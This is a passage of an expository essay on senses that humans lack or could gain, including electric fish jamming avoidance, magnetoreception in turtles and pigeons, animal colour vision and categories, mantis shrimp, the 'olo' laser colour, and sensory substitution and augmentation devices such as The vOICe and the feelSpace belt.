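But each fish has to know whether its frequency is the higher or the lower one. The neuroscientist Walter Heiligenberg spent much of his career working out how *Eigenmannia* does this, and found that it doesn't compare the two frequencies directly. Let *D* be the neighbour's frequency minus the fish's own, and *a* the strength of the neighbour's signal relative to the fish's own, which is usually small. At time *t*, the combined wave at the skin has roughly

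strength = 1 + *a* · cos(2π*Dt*)

timing lead = *a* · sin(2π*Dt*)

The timing lead is how far the combined wave runs ahead of the fish's own wave, and a negative lead means that it is running late. When *D* is positive, the combined wave runs early while it is fading and late while it is growing. When *D* is negative, this is reversed. The fish makes use of the difference in four steps:

1. Some receptors in its skin track the strength of the wave, and others mark the timing of each cycle.
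2. The neighbour's signal affects some parts of the body more than others. The brain compares the timing at different places, which makes up for not having a clean copy of the fish's own wave.
3. If the wave is early while it fades at the places most affected, the neighbour's frequency is higher. If it is late while it fades, the neighbour's frequency is lower.
4. The brain then slows down or speeds up the pacemaker, a group of cells in the hindbrain that sets the rhythm of the discharge, to move it away from the neighbour's frequency.

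*Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* reports that wild fish are less consistent than this. Some stayed at nearly the same frequency as a neighbour for long periods, which the researchers had not expected from laboratory experiments.

"Early while fading" is a strange thing for a brain to compute, and it would be useless to an animal that didn't produce its own signal. But the fish uses it to detect that its neighbour's frequency is higher, which is easy to say in plain words, and it seems to do only one thing with that information. Here the electric sense has shaped the fish's computation much more than it has produced a new category.

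### The magnetic compass and the magnetic map

Researchers distinguish two magnetic abilities in animals. As *Disruption of the sea turtle magnetic map sense by a magnetic pulse* explains, an animal with a magnetic compass uses the Earth's field to keep a heading, while an animal with a magnetic map uses it to assess where it is. An animal with only the compass is like a hiker who has a compass but no map and can walk due north without knowing whether home is that way.

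The map depends on how the field varies from place to place. One useful quantity is the inclination, the angle at which the field lines meet the ground. They run level with the ground at the magnetic equator and are vertical at the magnetic poles. If the Earth's field were that of a simple bar magnet, the two would be related by

tan(inclination) = 2 · tan(magnetic latitude)

At a magnetic latitude of 40 degrees, a half-degree change in inclination corresponds to about 60 kilometres. According to *Magnetic maps in animal navigation*, red-spotted newts can detect a change of that size. When researchers exposed newts to the inclination found 200 to 400 kilometres north of their home, the newts headed south, as if to return.

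Inclination gives only one coordinate. Field strength provides a second because the Earth's field is irregular, so over much of the globe the two vary in somewhat different directions and together form a rough grid. If the Earth's field were that of a perfect bar magnet, both would depend only on latitude, and strength would add nothing. Young loggerhead turtles respond to both inclination and strength.

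Wild turtles may not always need this magnetic information. Benhamou, Sudre and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Geomagnetic Cues in Green Turtle Open Sea Navigation*, note that green turtles with strong magnets glued to their heads had trouble getting home from 100 kilometres away. But other turtles fitted with magnets migrated more than 2,000 kilometres as well as untreated turtles did.

Goforth, Lohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Learned magnetic map cues and two mechanisms of magnetoreception in turtles*, tested whether young loggerheads can learn the magnetic field of a new place. They kept the turtles in tubs surrounded by electric coils that could reproduce the field at real locations, such as the Gulf of Mexico or the coast of Maine. For two months each turtle spent equal time in two fields but got food in only one of them. Captive loggerheads that expect food lift their heads out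 of the water, open their mouths, flap their flippers and spin in circles, which UNC-Chapel Hill's *Dancing turtles unlock scientific discovery* (2025) calls a little dance. The turtles learned to tell the two fields apart and danced more in the one where they had been fed. Cosmos reports that the researchers tested them again four months later.

The team then added a weak magnetic field that oscillated at radio frequency, which should disrupt one proposed type of magnetic sensor. The turtles still danced in the right field. The team tested their compass separately. Turtles normally swim south-west in a field like the one near Cape Verde, but with the oscillating field added, they set off in random directions. The disturbance affected the compass but not the map, which suggests that turtles have two magnetic senses that work in different ways.

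### How animals might detect the field

Nobody has yet conclusively identified a magnetic receptor in any animal. *Evidence for cephalic magnetic map receptors in sea turtles* points out that magnetic fields pass straight through living tissue, so the receptor could be almost anywhere in the body. Researchers have proposed sites from the eyes of birds to the abdomens of bees, and there are three main theories about how the receptor works.

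The first involves cryptochrome, a light-sensitive protein. When light hits it, an electron can jump from one part of the molecule to another, leaving two unpaired electrons, called a radical pair. Each electron has a property called spin, and the Earth's field slightly affects how the two spins change relative to each other. This affects the chemical reaction that follows. If an animal's eye held many such molecules lined up in the same direction, the reaction would depend on which way the animal was facing.

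Some behaviour fits this theory well. European robins need blue-green light to use their magnetic compass, which responds to the inclination of the field and so tells them which way is towards the pole or the equator, rather than north or south. The theory also predicts the turtles' trouble with the radio-frequency field. The evidence from the brain is weaker. Earlier researchers had reported cells in a visual area of the pigeon brain that respond to magnetic fields. *Extracellular recordings reveal absence of magneto sensitive units* describes a search for such cells at 91 sites in 24 pigeons, in darkness and under coloured lights, that found essentially none.

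Magnetite is a magnetic iron mineral that some animals make in their bodies. Tiny crystals of it could turn or pull in the Earth's field like compass needles and so trigger a nerve. This would work in the dark. *Spontaneous Magnetic Alignment by Yearling Snapping Turtles* describes a common view that magnetite supplies the map in birds and amphibians while radical pairs supply the compass. Researchers can test for magnetite with a brief, strong magnetic pulse, which could remagnetise the crystals but should have no lasting effect on a light-driven reaction. Such a pulse disrupted the map sense of sea turtles, which fits Goforth and colleagues' result. But researchers have not yet found the crystals in a working sensory cell. In blackcaps, for example, changing magnetic fields activate a part of the brainstem that handles signals from the face and beak, but *In Search for the Avian Trigeminal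 Magnetic Sensor* describes a continuing search for the sensor itself.

The third theory is induction, in which a voltage appears across a conductor as it moves through a magnetic field. Sharks and rays have sensitive electric receptors, and the seawater around them could complete the circuit. Most researchers long dismissed the idea for birds because air doesn't conduct. *Myths in magnetosensation* argues that they dismissed it too soon, because the circuit could be inside the animal, in the fluid-filled semicircular canals of the inner ear.

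A study of pigeons provides some support for this theory. In *A global screen for magnetically induced neuronal activity in the pigeon brain*, Nordmann, Balay and colleagues (2025) exposed pigeons to magnetic fields and searched the whole brain for neurons that responded. They labelled recently active cells, made the brain tissue transparent and scanned it with a thin sheet of light. Activity rose, even in darkness, in part of the forebrain and in a brainstem area that receives balance signals from the inner ear. The team also examined gene activity in single cells from the semicircular canals and found sensory cells with the molecular parts needed to detect small voltages.

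These results show a likely pathway, but they don't include a direct recording of the field producing a current in the canals, or show that pigeons use this pathway to navigate. David Keays, who works on the pigeon research at LMU Munich, doesn't think the inner ear mechanism is the only one. In LMU's *Pigeons detect magnetic fields through their inner ear*, he describes a "dark compass" in the inner ear and a light-dependent compass in the visual system, and suggests that different animals evolved magnetic senses separately.

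The mechanism could greatly affect what the animal experiences. If the compass is in the eye, a bird might see north as a pattern of light and shade across its view, while a signal from the inner ear might feel more like a sense of balance. Either would be a quality of experience that people lack. But the bird would use it to find direction, and people can get the same information from a compass or a belt that vibrates on the side facing north. For now, a magnetic sense looks like a new way to sense direction and position, and the evidence that it provides any new category is weak.

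The best candidate for a non-human concept is the turtle's grouping of places by their magnetic fields. If two stretches of coast had the same magnetic inclination and field strength, a turtle relying only on its magnetic map would treat them as one place. Geophysicists can describe that grouping with two numbers, so it is hardly beyond existing human concepts. It is also uncertain whether the turtles in Goforth and colleagues' study thought of the field as a place at all. They might have learned it as a signal for food, as a dog learns the sound of a tin being opened. The evidence that turtles think of the field as a place would be stronger if one were fed in the magnetic field of a distant bay, but only in a tub, and later swam towards the bay from somewhere else.

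## Colour in animals with different photoreceptors

People have no magnetic sense to compare with a turtle's, but they do have colour vision, which works differently in many animals. Colour vision depends on photoreceptors, the cells in the eye that respond to light. Most people have three types for colour, called cones, which respond best to short, medium and long wavelengths. Birds typically have four, including one for ultraviolet or violet light. Honeybees have three that cover a different range from ours, and some mantis shrimp have twelve. Researchers can measure how strongly each type responds to each wavelength, then calculate which differences between two lights an animal's photoreceptors register.

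### From a spectrum to a few numbers

The light that comes off a petal is a mixture of many wavelengths, and its spectrum is the amount of light at each one. A photoreceptor reduces this to a single number, the amount of light it absorbs. Zipple, Caves and colleagues (2019), in *Categorical colour perception occurs in both signalling and non-signalling colour ranges*, calculate the number for a bird's eye with the formula

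*Q* ∝ ∫ *S*(λ) · *R*(λ) · *I*(λ) dλ

*I* is the light falling on the surface at wavelength λ, *R* is the share that the surface reflects, and *S* is the receptor's sensitivity. The integral sums their product over all wavelengths, so nobody can tell from *Q* which wavelengths contributed to it. *Exploiting colour space geometry for visual stimulus design across animals* calls this the principle of univariance. Once a receptor has absorbed a photon, the effect is the same whatever the wavelength. A single type of receptor therefore can't distinguish a dim light it absorbs well from a bright light it absorbs poorly.

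An eye with three types of photoreceptor turns a spectrum into three numbers, and the brain works out colour by comparing them. Mathematically, this is a projection, like the shadow of a solid object on a wall. Just as differently shaped objects can cast the same shadow, different spectra can produce the same three numbers. Two lights or surfaces that match in this way are called metamers.

A made-up example has only five bands of light, all equally bright. The table gives the percentage of each band that two surfaces reflect.

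| | Ultraviolet | Blue | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Surface B | 60 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 50 |

Suppose that a person's short-wavelength cones absorb only blue, the medium ones green and yellow, and the long ones yellow and red. (Real cones overlap much more than this.) Surface A gives 20 for the short cones, 30 + 50 = 80 for the medium and 50 + 30 = 80 for the long. Surface B gives the same totals, with 20, 50 + 30 = 80 and 30 + 50 = 80. The two surfaces therefore look exactly the same colour to this person, although they reflect different amounts in four of the five bands. A bird with a fourth receptor for ultraviolet can tell them apart, because that receptor gets 10 from one surface and 60 from the other.

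The bird also has metamers. If surface B reflected only 10% of the ultraviolet, all four of the bird's numbers would match too. An eye doesn't need four receptor types to tell A from B. A honeybee has receptors for ultraviolet, blue and green, and its ultraviolet receptor is enough to tell them apart. The differences an eye can register depend on which receptors it has as well as how many.

Colour screens rely on metamers, which are different mixes of wavelengths that look the same to a person. Scientific American's *Parallels between shrimp and human color vision* gives the example of yellow, which can be a single wavelength from the middle of the rainbow or a mixture of red and green light from a television. An instrument that records hundreds of narrow wavelength bands would register the two as quite different.

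### Telling colours apart

A receptor calculation shows which colour differences an animal's eye can detect. Experiments are needed to tell whether the animal uses them. Researchers usually train it to expect food at one colour, then test whether it avoids another.

Some of the earliest work of this kind was on honeybees. A mixture of ultraviolet and yellow light, often called bee purple, stimulates a bee's ultraviolet and green receptors but not the blue one between them. No single wavelength can do that, so the mixture is a nonspectral colour. The only human equivalent is purple, which stimulates the short- and long-wavelength cones but the medium ones only weakly. Karl Daumer showed that bees could distinguish the mixture from ultraviolet alone and from yellow alone, and could tell apart mixtures with different proportions of the two.

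Birds could in theory see five kinds of nonspectral colour. In *Wild hummingbirds discriminate nonspectral colors*, Stoddard, Eyster and colleagues (2020) tested whether wild broad-tailed hummingbirds in the Colorado mountains can use them. They built two tubes, each with an ultraviolet, a blue, a green and a red LED behind a diffuser, and set them about a metre apart. They put a saucer of sugar solution next to one colour and a saucer of water next to the other. An observer recorded which saucer each arriving bird visited first, and the researchers regularly swapped the positions so that the birds couldn't rely on remembering where the sugar was.

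The researchers ran 19 experiments over three summers and recorded more than 6,000 visits. The birds could distinguish a mixture of ultraviolet and red from pure ultraviolet and from pure red, and could do the same with ultraviolet and green. They could also tell one mixture from another, such as 75% ultraviolet with 22% red from 23% ultraviolet with 71% red. The researchers used a statistical model to separate birds that had learned the current task from newcomers. With this model, they estimated that experienced birds chose the rewarded colour 83% of the time when nonspectral colours were involved, and 79% of the time when choosing between plain red and plain green. With two identical lights, the estimate was 58%, but it would have been nearer 50% if the model had allowed for birds doing worse than chance.

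Some of these pairs look the same to a person. In Popular Science's *Hummingbirds can see colors we can’t even imagine*, Stoddard describes watching birds learn to discriminate "between two colors that looked identical to me". Wild birds probably come across nonspectral colours often. Stoddard and colleagues calculated how 965 plumage colours and 2,350 plant colours would stimulate a hummingbird's cones, and found that about 30% of the plumage colours and 35% of the plant colours would be nonspectral. For human cones, the figures were 7% and 19%.

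The experiments don't quite prove that birds have four-dimensional colour vision, which would require showing that it takes four basic lights to match every colour a bird can see. But in one test, the two mixtures of ultraviolet and green stimulated the green-sensitive cone about equally, so the birds couldn't have told them apart with that cone alone. Hummingbirds also don't seem to choose between ultraviolet lights by brightness. Most likely, their brains compare signals from the green-sensitive cone and the cone that detects ultraviolet. If so, the birds compute a feature that no human brain does. The study doesn't show what this feature means to them, and University of Maryland's *Hummingbirds See Colors Humans Can Only Imagine* reports the researchers' caution that nonspectral colours are probably nothing special to a bird.

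### Sorting colours into groups

Telling two colours apart is different from putting them in different categories. According to *NICE*, a paper on computer models of colour naming, people can distinguish nearly two million colours, but a typical person can recall only about 30 colour categories.

Caves, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Categorical perception of colour signals in a songbird*, tested whether zebra finches perceive colours in categories. Males' beaks range from light orange to dark red, and females prefer the redder ones. The researchers chose eight colours across this range, spaced about equally for a zebra finch's eye, and made paper discs that were either plain or half one colour and half another. They taught 26 females that food was hidden only under the two-coloured discs. In each trial a bird faced two of these and four plain ones, and passed if it flipped both two-coloured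 discs before any plain one. A bird choosing at random would pass one trial in 15 on average.

A bird tends to fail if it can't see, or barely notices, that the two halves of a disc differ. Measured from either end of the range, the pass rate rose most between the fifth and sixth colours, which suggested a boundary there. The researchers then tested pairs two steps apart. Birds passed 26 percentage points more often when the pair straddled the boundary than when it didn't, even though the colours were about equally far apart. Crossing the boundary helped as much as moving roughly three steps within a category.

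The orange and red colours also differed in brightness, as real beaks do, which complicates the result. Caves and colleagues ran a version with grey discs and concluded that brightness may contribute to the boundary but can't fully explain it. Zipple and colleagues avoided the problem by testing 17 of the finches on seven equally bright colours from blue to green, which have no known role in zebra finch courtship. They also found a boundary, between the second and third colours, although the birds were better at telling apart colours within a category than they had been with orange and red.

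Tests on Bengalese finches, close relatives of zebra finches, suggest that the categories are not a product of the eye. Bengalese finches are black, brown and white, with no orange or red signals, and their cones are probably very similar to those of zebra finches. In *Comparison of Categorical Color Perception in Two Estrildid Finches*, Caves, Green and colleagues (2020) gave ten of them the same test and found no category boundary. The birds' performance depended on how much the two halves differed in hue and brightness.

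Macaques encode colour much as people do, but Garside and colleagues found that they don't share a common set of colour categories, according to a summary that Bownds (2025) quotes in *The origin of color categories*. When Garside's team gave people the same test, the team did find categories, but not the ones it expected from earlier surveys of colour words. In *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, Feibes, Loggia and colleagues then trained two macaques for nine years on twelve coloured shapes in six hues. These monkeys did acquire categories, though the sample was small. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* reviews older evidence for stable colour categories in pigeons, chicks and goldfish, alongside recent doubts.

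If these results hold up, animals with nearly the same receptors can end up with different colour categories, or with none, depending on what colours are useful for. That supports the idea that a learner keeps the differences that serve its objective. The finches' boundary between orange and red isn't a non-human concept, since people draw one there too, and no one tested whether female finches use it to choose a mate. The finches also learned to look for two-coloured discs with a single pair of colours and then applied the rule to other pairs, but "two-coloured" is an ordinary human concept too.

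### Twelve receptor types and poor discrimination

Mantis shrimp are small predators, mostly of tropical reefs, and only distant relatives of shrimp. A band across the middle of each eye has four rows of colour-sensing units, each with three types of receptor. Together, the twelve types cover wavelengths from deep ultraviolet to far red. They do not necessarily give the animal twelve-dimensional colour vision, far richer than ours, although this once seemed plausible.

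*A different form of color vision in mantis shrimp* (Thoen, How and colleagues, 2014) tested how far apart two wavelengths had to be before the animals could distinguish them, and reported "surprisingly poor performance". *Behavioural evidence of spectral opponent processing in the visual system* (Wang and Marshall, 2025) compares the results with those for other animals. Depending on the part of the spectrum, mantis shrimp need a difference of 15 to 25 nanometres, while people need 1 to 8, goldfish 3 to 20 and honeybees 5 to 20.

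The reason may lie in how the receptors' signals are processed. Most colour vision is opponent, meaning that it subtracts one receptor's signal from another's, as the elephantnose fish's electric colour does. Where two receptors' sensitivities overlap, a small shift in wavelength raises one signal and lowers the other, so the difference between them changes noticeably. Three broadly tuned receptors can therefore distinguish lights only a nanometre apart.

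Thoen's team proposed that mantis shrimp recognise colours without subtracting one receptor type's signal from another's. The animal would sweep its eyes slowly over an object and identify the colour from the pattern of activity across all twelve types, with the strongest signal counting most. Researchers have compared this to a barcode reader and to the way the inner ear sorts sound by frequency. Recognition might be quick and need little processing, but lights that most strongly excite the same receptor type would be hard to tell apart. If only the strongest signal counted, the twelve types would divide the range from 300 to 700 nanometres into bands about 33 nanometres wide.

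*Colour vision in stomatopod crustaceans* (Streets, England and Marshall, 2022) cites calculations that an opponent system needs only about four receptor types over this range to extract almost all the colour information found on Earth. Natural spectra tend to be smooth, so a fifth broad receptor would mostly duplicate the information from the first four. A barcode system needs its twelve types because each covers one part of the spectrum.

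Later experiments complicate this account. A pale colour and a grey both excite all twelve photoreceptor types fairly evenly, so an animal that relied only on a barcode should confuse them. An earlier study had found that one species couldn't tell a light blue from greys. Streets and colleagues tested a smaller species with pale and strong versions of red, orange, green and blue, using coloured cable ties as feeding dishes. It learned to distinguish all of them from grey and, if anything, did better with the pale ones.

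Wang and Marshall covered the tanks of this smaller species with coloured plastic, so that only a few receptor types got much light. The animals had to pick the colour they were trained on over two greys, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. Animals trained on green chose correctly in 76% of trials under green light, and those trained on red in 74% under red light, about as well as each group did in daylight. Animals trained on blue fell from 76% in daylight to 40% under blue light, no better than guessing, perhaps because the blue and grey ties had become too similar. Only 20 of the 69 animals performed reliably enough to count, and only four of those were in the blue group. Wang and Marshall conclude that mantis shrimp combine the two methods, comparing receptors within a row and reading the overall pattern.

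Mantis shrimp have the widest set of colour receptors known, but so far they appear worse than people at telling wavelengths apart. They may make finer distinctions when more depends on it. In National Geographic's *The mantis shrimp sees like a satellite*, the vision researcher Thomas Cronin wonders whether they judge a mate's colours more carefully than food. Their barcode-like colour code might divide colours at places where no human language does, and the resulting groups would be candidates for non-human categories. Testing this would require mapping which colours the animals treat as the same, which tests of the smallest difference they can detect don't do. The code may not be entirely foreign, though. In *Evolution of neural computations*, Zaidi, Marshall and colleagues (2014) see a parallel with how primates decode colour, except that primates do it deep in the brain and mantis shrimp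 do it near the eye.

### Adding a receptor

Comparisons between species do not settle whether a brain needs to evolve along with its receptors. Researchers have tested this by adding a receptor without changing the brain.

Mice normally have two cone pigments. *Genetically Altered Mice See a More Colorful World* describes a study in which Gerald Jacobs, Jeremy Nathans and colleagues (2007) gave mice the gene for the human long-wavelength pigment. The gene was on the X chromosome, so females with one altered copy had their usual short-wavelength pigment, plus the other mouse pigment in some cones and the human pigment in others. The team showed them three panels, two bluish-green and one orange, and gave them a drop of soy milk for choosing the orange one. Live Science (2007) reports that the mice took 10,000 trials to learn this but then chose correctly 80% of the time, while normal mice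 continued to choose correctly only a third of the time.

In 2009, another team used gene therapy to add a missing pigment to the eyes of adult squirrel monkeys that had been red-green colour-blind since birth. *Plasticity in perception* notes that the monkeys "became trichromatic in their color discriminations", meaning they could tell apart colours that take three receptor types to separate. This was in one way more surprising than the mouse result, because the monkeys' brains had finished developing before the new signal arrived.

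It is unclear what either animal experienced. The obvious interpretation is that red and green now look different to the monkeys, as they do to most people, but *Testing Vision Is Not Testing For Vision* gives two reasons for doubt. The treated cones kept their old connections, so the brain may still interpret them as green cones that happen to respond better to red light. And since the treatment reached only part of the retina, a monkey could pass the test by noticing that a target looks brighter or darker in the treated part than elsewhere, without gaining a new dimension of colour.

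A brain could in principle learn from visual input that it has a new cone type. Cones of the same type respond more alike to natural scenes than cones of different types. *Unsupervised Learning of Cone Spectral Classes from Natural Images* shows that a program can use these correlations to work out how many types there are and which type each cone belongs to. It is unknown whether mouse or monkey brains do anything similar.

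The first gene therapies for colour blindness are now giving human patients the chance to describe the change. *A demonstration of cone function plasticity after gene therapy in achromatopsia* covers four children, aged 10 to 15, who were born without working cones. After treatment, two showed signals from cones in the visual part of the brain, in a pattern that untreated patients lack. So a human brain can, at least sometimes, respond to a type of receptor that has never sent it signals before, though these children were gaining a sense that most people already have.

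Tetrachromats, people with four cone types, are a closer parallel to the mice. Some women have four because they carry two slightly different versions of a medium- or long-wavelength pigment gene, one on each X chromosome. This doesn't guarantee a fourth dimension of colour, because the extra pigment usually absorbs almost the same light as one of the others, and the brain still has to compare its signal with the rest. A woman who gained the extra dimension should be able to tell apart lights that are metamers for everyone else, which is a better test than a large colour vocabulary or a good eye for paint.

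### A colour that no natural light produces

The short-wavelength (S) and long-wavelength (L) cones between them respond to every wavelength that the medium-wavelength (M) cone responds to, so any ordinary light that stimulates M also stimulates at least one of the others. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, avoided this by aiming a laser at individual cells.

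The researchers first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each of five people's retinas and identified each cone's type. They then tracked the eye's constant small movements and aimed 100,000 tiny pulses of laser light a second at the M cones only. The subjects saw a square, a little under twice the width of the full moon, to one side of where they were looking. The researchers call its colour olo.

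To measure olo, the researchers asked subjects to match it with an adjustable light. The purest teal that ordinary light can produce is a single wavelength, and the subjects chose wavelengths between 501 and 512 nanometres. But they could get a match only by first adding white light to the olo square to make it paler. Undiluted olo must therefore be more saturated than any natural teal. When the researchers deliberately misdirected the pulses by two cones, subjects saw the laser's own colour instead. In another test, subjects could identify the direction of a red line on an olo background, but they could only guess when the researchers misdirected the pulses.

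The evidence that the signal was new is strong, even though three of the five subjects were also authors and Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light the cones captured went to the intended cells. The evidence for a new kind of experience is weaker. Subjects rated olo four out of four for saturation, against an average of 2.9 for the single-wavelength lights, but they put it in a familiar colour category, calling it "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish". They were using their usual three cone types, so olo extended the saturation scale they already had.

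Fong and colleagues also suggest using the laser to drive some of a person's cones as if they contained a fourth pigment, to see whether the person learns to use the extra signal. Unlike the mice and monkeys, the person could say whether they saw a new colour or only had a new way to tell old ones apart.

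## Devices and training that give people a new sense

Long before anyone aimed a laser at single cones, researchers were sending people unfamiliar information through their working senses of touch and hearing. Some of this is sensory substitution, in which a device delivers information that one sense normally supplies, such as the shape of a cup, through another sense. Sensory augmentation delivers information that no human sense supplies, such as the direction of magnetic north.

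Only augmentation can show whether an adult can gain a perceptual concept that nobody had before. Someone born blind who learns to recognise a cup from vibrations on their back already knows cups from drinking out of them, so the vibrations are a new cue for a concept they already have. An augmentation device may also supply only a new cue, as a pocket compass does, so how the wearer uses the signal matters.

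### Pictures on the skin

*Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969), by Paul Bach-y-Rita and four colleagues in San Francisco, describes a machine that turned television pictures into touch. The user sat in a dental chair and steered a television camera on a tripod. The back of the chair held 400 small vibrators in a square about 25 centimetres across. Each vibrator buzzed when its part of the picture was lit, so a white circle in front of the camera became a buzzing disc on the user's back.

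*Seeing with the skin*, the fuller account that White, Saunders and colleagues on the team published a year later, describes tests on 30 blind people, 25 of them blind from birth, and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people. Learning depended heavily on moving the camera. With a fixed camera and no correction, people were still close to chance after 60 attempts to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. When they could sweep the camera across the shapes and were corrected immediately, they reached 100% accuracy within 54 attempts and answered in a second or less.

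Seven people blind from birth each spent more than 40 hours in the chair and learned about 25 everyday objects, such as a telephone and a stuffed animal. A new object could take 15 minutes to identify at first, but often took only ten seconds by the fifth time. They could also describe how objects were arranged on a table, even when one partly hid another. One clue was that objects further back appeared higher in the picture.

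People described feelings on their backs when the camera was still, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Some ducked when a sudden turn of the zoom lever enlarged the image on their backs. White and colleagues suggested that people locate a sensation in the outside world when it changes with their own movements.

One of the blind users was a psychologist who had taught students for years that an object takes up more of the view as it comes closer. In the chair he felt this happen for the first time, and it surprised him even though he could already explain it. This is probably as close as sensory substitution gets to a new perceptual concept, and sighted people already have this one.

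### Pictures in sound

The vOICe (the capital letters stand for "Oh I see"), invented by Peter Meijer, turns pictures into sound. *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility* describes a version in which the software plays each picture, a grid of 64 by 64 pixels, from left to right, with higher pixels as higher notes and brighter pixels as louder ones. A bright line climbing from the bottom left to the top right sounds like a rising tone. The outline of a square sounds like a burst of many notes at once for the left side, then two steady notes for the top and bottom, then another burst for the right side.

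Trained users can find their way around, point at objects, and recognise and sort them. But Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, point out that nobody had shown that users could follow or identify several objects at once, as sighted people easily do. *Early acquisition efficiency in visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (August 2026) still lists the effort of learning as one of the main obstacles to wider use.

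Users disagree about what the experience is like. Auvray and colleagues asked blindfolded sighted people, many of whom compared locating an object to seeing and identifying one to hearing. Some thought the experience was more like having sonar.

### Seeing or reading?

Deroy and Auvray argue that using a device like The vOICe resembles reading more than seeing. A child learning to read already understands speech. She learns a code that links marks on paper to words she knows, and with practice the decoding becomes automatic. Reading gives her a second route to those words, built on the first, but we wouldn't say she hears with her eyes. Similarly, users of The vOICe learn a largely arbitrary code that links sounds to shapes and objects they already know.

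The comparison explains some otherwise puzzling facts about training. Teachers usually explain the code in words, while babies learn to see without such instruction. Learners identify a new object faster if it belongs to a category they trained on, so they seem to use their knowledge of the category as well as the sound. Someone who picks out a right angle by ear also relies on knowing what a right angle is. Deroy and Auvray accept that the comparison works less well for the dental chair, because a square felt on the skin has much the same layout as a square in view and needs little decoding.

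Bach-y-Rita took the opposite view in *Tactile Sensory Substitution for Blindness*: "We see with our brain, not our eyes." His reason was that the retina turns the image into nerve pulses, so the image itself never reaches the brain. If so, pulses from the skin might serve equally well. Users of the touch device could catch a ball rolling across a table, and it is hard to imagine anyone doing that by deciphering a code. The ducking, which White and colleagues mention only in passing, also suggests that users weren't deciphering one. The best-known report of objects seeming to move off the skin and into space comes from one user, a philosophy student named Guarniero, who wrote that the sensations "no longer felt as if they were on my back". Deroy and Auvray think philosophers have relied too heavily on his report.

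Brain scans show that practice with these devices increases activity in the visual cortex, but this doesn't prove that the experience is visual. In an experiment that Deroy and Auvray describe, researchers used magnetic pulses to stimulate the visual cortex of people who had trained with a touch display on the tongue. Three of eight people who had lost their sight early, and one of five who had lost it late, felt something on their tongue. None had felt this before training.

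Both sides can be partly right, since a skill might begin as decoding and become more like perception with use. Either way, users come to recognize shapes, places and objects that were familiar before training. To test whether sensory substitution could go further, researchers would have to present users with things they had no concept of, and Deroy and Auvray knew of no study that had tried this.

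### Learning to echolocate

Some blind people click with their mouths and listen for the echoes, much as bats do but at frequencies people can hear. According to *Visual sensory stimulation interferes with people’s ability to echolocate object size*, they can judge an object's shape, size, distance, position and movement from the echoes. Sighted people can learn this too, though on average they are not as good at it.

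Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, scanned two blind expert echolocators, one who lost their sight early in life and one who lost it late, while they listened to recordings of their own clicks. Some recordings included the echoes, and others had no echoes but were otherwise acoustically matched. The echoes produced extra activity in the calcarine cortex, where visual processing normally begins in the brain, but no detectable difference in the auditory cortex. Later studies have also been small. One listed in *Neural substrates of spatial processing and navigation in blindness* compared six people blind from an early age with three sighted people as they judged the direction of a path from echoes. Only the blind group used areas at the back of the brain that normally handle vision.

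*Retinotopic-like maps of spatial sound in primary ‘visual’ cortex* (Norman and Thaler, 2019) provides better evidence that activity in a visual area doesn't just mean the listener is imagining a scene. In sighted people, the first visual area is a map of the view, with the centre of gaze at one end and the edges towards the other. Norman and Thaler found a similar map of sound positions there in blind expert echolocators. The better someone was at echolocating, the closer their map was to a sighted person's, and the researchers ruled out imagery as the explanation.

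This is more than most people would expect of a skill that resembles reading, and it suggests that regular use can build a learned skill deep into the brain's handling of space. But the skill still concerns space, and as with the mustached bat, an unusual route through the brain leads to a quantity that everyone already has a word for.

### A belt that points north

The feelSpace belt adds a new sense (augmentation) rather than replacing a lost one (substitution). It has a ring of vibrators and an electronic compass, and the vibrator nearest magnetic north buzzes. When the wearer turns left, the buzz moves round to the right.

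Saskia Nagel and colleagues introduced the belt in a 2005 study, which found that wearers got better at returning to the start of a simple walk. The study had four wearers, according to *Can perception be extended to a “feel of north”?* (Witzel, Lübbert and colleagues, 2022). A larger study followed, reported by Kaspar and colleagues (2014) and by König, Schumann and colleagues in *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies* (2016). These two papers describe the same people, so they don't count as independent evidence.

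Nine people wore the belt during all their waking hours for seven weeks and spent about an hour and a half a day exploring outdoors. Five others did the same outdoor training without a belt. By the end, eight of the nine wearers said they had developed a new sense of space, and none of the controls did. "Space is getting wider and deeper," one wearer reported in the sixth week. Others felt the buzz as a pointer to places such as the university or a desk at home, or said they now used it without noticing it. Kaspar and colleagues concluded that the wearers' perception of the space around them had changed, but that they had not come to perceive the magnetic field itself. Some wearers had begun to notice how objects lined up with the points of the compass, as if this were a property of the objects.

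The measurements are much less striking. König and colleagues had each person memorise numbers while being led along a winding path of about 20 metres, then asked them to walk straight back to the start. Before training, the belt made both groups slightly worse at this. Afterwards it seemed to help the wearers, but the change was not statistically significant. With only 14 people, the test could easily have missed a real benefit. König and colleagues add that the inner ear may track direction well enough over such a short walk without the belt.

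Wearers' ratings of their perception of space rose by 0.11 points a week on a five-point scale, while the controls' hardly changed. But most of the statements they rated were about ordinary things, such as knowing how streets relate to one another or where home is. Someone who had gained only a better sense of direction could agree with all of them. The controls also knew they had no belt, so expectation may have raised the wearers' ratings.

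The evidence from sleep and brain activity is mixed. Wearers had more REM (dream) sleep on the first night, which fits learning a new skill. König and colleagues had also predicted a rise in another sleep rhythm, but it fell. Brain activity during a virtual navigation task changed over the seven weeks, but not significantly more in wearers than in controls, so the belt may not have caused the change.

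*Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (2023) describes a virtual reality experiment that comes closer to matching the reports with behaviour. People who had trained with the belt and then used it to explore a virtual environment learned the compass directions and the overall layout better, though individuals differed a great deal.

### A waterfall in the north

Schumann and O’Regan (2017), in *Sensory augmentation*, suspected that the way the belt signals direction was part of the problem. Nothing in nature indicates a distant direction by buzzing at the waist, so the wearer has to learn an arbitrary link between the two. Their device plays the sound of a waterfall through headphones. Sensors track the head, and software filters the sound much as a person's head and outer ears would, so the waterfall always seems to be in the north.

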